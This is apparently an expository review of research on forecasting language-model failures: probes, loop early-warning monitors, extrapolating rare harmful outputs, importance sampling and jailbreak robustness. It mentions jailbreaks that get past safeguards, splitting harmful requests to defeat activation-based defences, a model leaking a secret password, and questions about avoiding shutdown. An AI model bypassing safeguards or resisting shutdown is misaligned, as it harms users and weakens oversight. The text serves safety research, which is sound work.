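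Training can improve a model's stated confidence, and with it the Brier score, without improving its answers. A model that gets every question wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score of zero. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a small Qwen model was trained with a reward that combined correctness and the Brier score. Its Brier score on AIME generally improved during training, while its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

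A linear probe uses the model's internal activity instead. It multiplies each number in one of the model's layers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) applied such probes to models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after each model had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and they did better than the models' stated confidence. This suggests that a model's internal activity can contain information about whether it will answer correctly that is missing from its stated confidence.

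A probe can also predict whether a model's answer will be wrong after the model has started to reason. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe 48 tokens into the reasoning and excluded every response that had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, with a margin of error of at least 0.06 either way because only 45 of the 412 remaining responses were wrong. A fine-tuned language model predicted the outcome better than the probe.

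### Warning before a failure begins

A forecast made during generation is most useful if it comes early enough to stop the failure. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show that a detector can score almost perfectly on the usual measures without giving any early warning. They studied repetitive degeneration, in which a model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches its length limit. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the limit had an AUROC of about 0.999, but by then the loop has already used up the whole response.

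Their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, requires someone to mark the onset, the token at which each failure begins. It has three steps:

1. On validation data, set the alarm threshold to keep a chosen kind of error within a limit. For loops, the researchers let at most 5% of healthy responses raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor on test responses with that threshold fixed.
3. Compare the time of each alarm with the onset.

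De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, marked where the loops began, and people checked its work on the test responses. The researchers trained linear probes to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the onset. These are the results for probes that leave the model's activity unchanged:

| Model | Looping test responses | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
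|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 116 | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 284 | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 315 | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The percentages cover only looping responses that triggered an alarm, but the probes raised one for nearly all looping responses. On Mistral, the probe detects loops reliably but usually too late to prevent them. Six simpler monitors, based on the response's length, its repetition so far or the model's confidence, gave early warnings at most slightly more often than random alarms did.

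De Negri and colleagues also trained probes that read a modified copy of the model's layers. These probes flagged more than twice as many of the tokens just before a loop, but many of the extra flags came long before the loop. The share of loops with an early warning barely rose.

Most responses are healthy, so even a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate allows many false alarms. Each model's test set had about 3,650 responses. At the measured false-alarm rates, roughly 200 healthy Apertus responses would raise an alarm, compared with 116 looping ones. Loops were more common on Llama and Mistral, where there would be about 180 and 170 false alarms, compared with 284 and 315 loops. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but the researchers haven't tested any such intervention.

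The probes may also rely partly on response length, since on Apertus and Llama a loop typically begins after a healthy response would have ended. On prompts from two sources left out of training, the probes for Llama and Mistral still detected almost every loop, but the share with an early warning fell to 20% and 12%, respectively.

PREWARN could apply to other failures with an identifiable onset, such as the first unsupported claim in an answer. De Negri and colleagues leave this to future work, and it isn't clear that internal activity would change before a false claim as it does before some loops.

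### Newer models and questions that look easy

The demand ratings describe the questions, so people can reuse them for a new model, but the forecaster has to learn from that model's own successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues found that a reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same ability profiles as the full set, which reduces the testing needed. The strongest model in their 2025 comparison, o1, was already 84.3% accurate and answered many level-5 questions correctly, so the scales need higher levels and harder questions for stronger models. A probe is even more closely tied to one model because its weights are fitted to that model's internal activity, and outsiders can't use one on a model whose internals are private.

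People without such tools predict poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than random guessing. They also cite Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that after interacting with a model, people tend to overestimate how well it will do next, especially if the model is large and the stakes are high.

A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, even in the same subject. It also found that people's predictions become less reliable as models become more capable. In later work, however, predictions based on demand ratings improved with model size. Among the Llama models, the AUROC on new benchmarks rose steadily from 0.716 at one billion parameters to 0.818 at 405 billion. So larger models can surprise people more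 even as their failures become easier to predict with the right information. Part of the rise in AUROC may come from the choice of questions, since few were easy enough for the weakest models.

Small changes to a request still cause failures in strong models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter measure of reliability. On instructions involving a word count, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on reliable@10, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. GPT-5 was much steadier, but its ordinary accuracy still overstated its reliability.

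*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that larger models are less reliable in long answers. In the preprint, larger models started a response with more knowledge, but that knowledge deteriorated faster as the response went on. A common warning signal, variation in meaning across repeated answers, appeared about 30% less often in a state with nearly four times as many fabrications. But the preprint measures deterioration by disagreement with a stronger model rather than by counting factual errors. If the result holds up, forecasts made before a long answer begins will miss some of its errors, and the model's own uncertainty won't reveal them later.

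## Forecasting rare failures of language models from a small test

Methods that predict individual wrong answers need many failures to learn from, but a company about to release a language model may never have seen the model's rarest failures. It still needs to know how many to expect. Researchers have tried to forecast that number by measuring how close the model comes to failing on each test input. Their forecasts are often within a factor of ten when the test contains the same kinds of input as later use, but they can be far too low when it doesn't.

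### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of all inputs. If we test it on $n$ inputs drawn independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{and so}\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes a million trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but it would take about three billion trials without a failure to show that a billion uses would produce no more than one failure on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent for this reason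 once the public uses a model.

A test with no failures also can't distinguish a failure rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the number of failures is almost always zero when the rate is far below $1/n$, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

### How close a query comes to failure

A language model draws its words at random, so it may answer the same query harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that a single answer to each test query shows the unwanted behaviour. They base their forecasts on this elicitation probability, which differs from query to query even when every answer in the test was harmless.

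If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, researchers can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers. For a broader behaviour, they have to sample many answers to each query and count the bad ones, which takes much more computation.

They use these probabilities to forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in deployment
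- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once

### Extending a straight line

To forecast the worst of $n$ queries from a test of $m$ queries, Jones and colleagues take these steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
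2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate what share $S$ of all queries would score at least as high. For the $i$-th highest score, this estimate is $i/(m+1)$.
4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
5. Find the score at which the line gives $S = 1/n$, and convert it back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

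The conversion stretches the range from 0 to 1 over all real numbers, so the extended line can never give a probability above 1. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel type, for which $\ln S$ is nearly a straight line at high scores. They argue for this type informally, by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training.

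In an invented example with 999 test queries, the riskiest query produces a bad answer once in 10,000 tries and the tenth riskiest once in 100 million. The scores of the eight queries between them lie on the line through the scores of those two.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a bad answer | Score $\psi$ | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Tenth-highest test score |
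| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Highest test score |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.69. This halves the exponent of the riskiest query's probability of a bad answer, which goes from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$. The forecast is therefore that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce a bad answer 10% of the time. If the probabilities of all 100,000 queries follow the line, the chance of at least one bad answer when each is asked once is about 36%. Someone who asked each of the 999 test queries once would have had about a 99.99% chance of seeing no bad answers.

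### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers measured how likely four models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. The four were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their base models. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

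For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 250. Forecasts from the line were off by 1.7 orders on average, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders on average, so fitting a line is usually fairly accurate but sometimes fails badly.

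The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

The average errors for different test and deployment sizes, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Method | Test queries | 10,000 in deployment | 50,000 in deployment | 90,000 in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
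| Straight line | 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Straight line | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

A larger test improved the line's forecasts much more than the log-normal method's. With 100 test queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which may not show how the extreme scores behave. The last two columns are noisier than the first because 100,000 queries leave room for only one deployment set of 50,000 or more.

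The line's forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the line's error, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on broader behaviours. In one experiment, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword suggesting useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that a developer might give a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5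 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do in more open-ended situations.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of worst-case risk on a benchmark of harmful requests, but its setup made forecasting easier. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and randomly assigned 30% of these 7,725 queries to the test set and the rest to the deployment set. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and almost every request had at least one paraphrase in the test set.

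None of these experiments comes close to the scale of real use. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would cost too much. They expect the line to extend that far but haven't shown that it does.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the line's errors come from.

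Part of the error is noise, because the ten highest scores in a random test won't fall exactly on a straight line even if the true scores do. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity averages about 1 in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The two figures are much closer for the tenth-highest score, at 1 in 100 and about 1 in 105. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too steeply.

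The true scores may also follow a curve. The forecast is too high if they level off further out and too low if they rise faster and faster. This error depends on the model.

The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. The line fitted to the test results would describe only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast could be far too low.

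Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the real worst probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

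These figures come from each model's least favourable deployment size and a very small test. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores they tried, including the probability that a small Qwen3 model begins its response with an offensive word. So on real prompts the line can be too high as well as too low, and the size of the test can change the direction of the error.

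### When no forecaster can succeed

A better formula can correct for curvature, but it may not help when the small test is missing some kinds of input. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster given only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

Two models could behave identically on every common input but differ on one rare kind, where the first gives a harmful answer once in a billion tries and the second does so 90% of the time, a difference of almost nine orders of magnitude. A test without any of these inputs can't distinguish the models, so any forecast based on the test alone must be off by about 4.5 orders of magnitude or more for at least one of them. The same problem arises when estimating accuracy at a new hospital without labels.

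Someone who knew about the rare kind of input could add examples of it to the test. A forecaster could also always predict the worst. That forecast would never be too low, but it would be useless for deciding which model to release. The argument doesn't apply when scores on common and rare inputs are related, and the better results of Jones and colleagues suggest they often are.

### Training a model to be forecastable

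Schwarzer and Niekum responded by keeping the forecasting method and changing the model. They repeatedly split a set of training inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fitted the line to the test set, measured its error on the worst scores in the deployment set, and used gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters to reduce this error.

A model could also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a bad answer rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore ignored any part of the gradient that would raise an input's risk.

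They tested the method in two controlled settings. In a password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had instructions never to reveal a secret word, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. In a simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller each approach made the squared error of the forecast on new passwords and layouts:

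| Approach | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Training directly for low risk or high reward | below 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | below 6 | 6 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, plus a correction | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct training, plus a correction | below 6 | 26 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes a typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller. In the grid, ordinary training for reward did just as well until the researchers added a correction to both methods.

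The risk score in the password game covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

In the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, training lowered the forecast error, but the models could no longer answer ordinary questions, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. A version that limited how far training could change the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

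The argument about missing kinds of input still applies to this training, because its data included the strong attacks and the layouts with many traps. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and layouts, but not new kinds of danger. The training also requires scores for large sets of inputs, so Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful for someone who needs many later forecasts from small tests.

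### Searching for rare inputs

Another approach is to search for the inputs that cause a failure and then correct for having searched. Wu and Hilton tested this method, called importance sampling, on small language models with one, two and four layers. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of input $x$ and $R(x)$ is its probability during the search, then

$$\text{failure rate} = \text{average over inputs drawn from } R \text{ of } \frac{P(x)}{R(x)} \times \text{failure}(x)$$

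where $\text{failure}(x)$ is 1 if the input causes the failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails only when a certain word appears, and that word normally appears in one input in a million. If we put it in half of our test inputs, half of them fail. Each failure counts as $0.000001/0.5$, or two millionths, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. A few hundred tests are enough, but only if we know which word to look for.

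In the experiments, a "failure" meant that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next, which is harmless. Wu and Hilton chose tokens that were ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They found the true rates by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

An alternative to importance sampling is to extrapolate from a model's internal activity, which doesn't require finding a failure. The better of two such methods splits each recorded internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 recorded states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is not exactly true. Importance sampling was more accurate on average than either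 method for all three models.

Importance sampling can't work if the search finds no input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. One can still easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and estimates the probability as zero.

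The ranking of the methods also depends on how one scores their errors. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those rates in practice, and propose a penalty that stays finite at zero.

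They also propose a new method that works on internal activity in stages, so that a one-in-a-billion event becomes a series of much more likely steps. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. That might make it preferable for someone checking for a catastrophe, though someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer the new method.

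Importance sampling requires the normal probability of each input, which Wu and Hilton knew because they had generated every token independently. Nobody knows this probability for real users' messages, although a second language model could approximate it. The line forecast needs only a random sample of messages, but it can't detect kinds of messages missing from the sample, which a search might find. Schwarzer and Niekum add that a search produces many failures on purpose, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

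### When people choose the inputs

All of these estimates assume that inputs arrive at random from a known source. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it repeatedly or publish it, so a failure rate of 3 per million random prompts doesn't limit how often that attacker will succeed. Jones and colleagues used harmful requests that imitated attackers, but the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source.

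Schwarzer and Niekum proved that a slight change in the source of prompts can ruin a forecast. Two sources can be almost identical by standard statistical measures while their worst scores at a large enough deployment size differ by any amount, because a few extreme prompts barely affect those measures. In their password game, testing on only the mildest family of prompts and forecasting the others raised the squared error of the untrained model's forecast from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same kind of split reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but required samples of the harsher prompts.

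A forecast can account for attackers if we know how much more common they make dangerous prompts. If they make prompts at every high level of risk at most 100 times as common, we can forecast as if there were 100 times as many queries. In the invented example, this would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 10% to about 56%. But nobody knows the right multiplier for attackers who are still inventing new methods, and it could be enormous.

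For image classifiers, researchers replaced this unknown with a fixed rule, such as a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, search for and measure.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to bypass its safeguards. It succeeds if the answer is harmful, but a harmful answer has no formal definition, unlike a misclassified image. It makes sense to limit an attack on an image classifier to small changes, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat should still be classified as a cat. Jailbreak prompts have no such natural limit, because a language model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the prompt. Some attackers can also retrain the model. However, some successes are trivial, such as getting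 a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied.

Searching for inputs that cause failures is harder for language models than for image classifiers because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can. Researchers therefore often search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a phrase of agreement, but even this search is inefficient. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. This makes a failed automated search even weaker evidence of safety for language models than for image classifiers.

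To measure success, researchers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it's harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a fair test must also measure how helpful the model remains over an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often change their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat.

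### Could language models be easier to protect?

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that preventing jailbreaks is simpler than making an image classifier robust. A classifier must label every real cat as a cat, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. A defender could therefore look for signs of a forbidden answer in the model's internal activity and block it, however the attacker phrased the request. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and that new attacks have already defeated some defences based on internal activity.

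Others say the field is already making progress, because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks, but say that most models still produce harmful answers under stronger ones. A lower average success rate for attacks is an improvement for a company worried about casual misuse, but it is much less reassuring if a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

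A third objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from artificial exercises to real security. Researchers could still set a limited problem for language models, such as one where an attacker can add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend well-defined problems of this kind for scientific work. Resisting such attacks wouldn't make a model safe from people who ignore the limit, but researchers could compare defences under the same rule, as they do with images.
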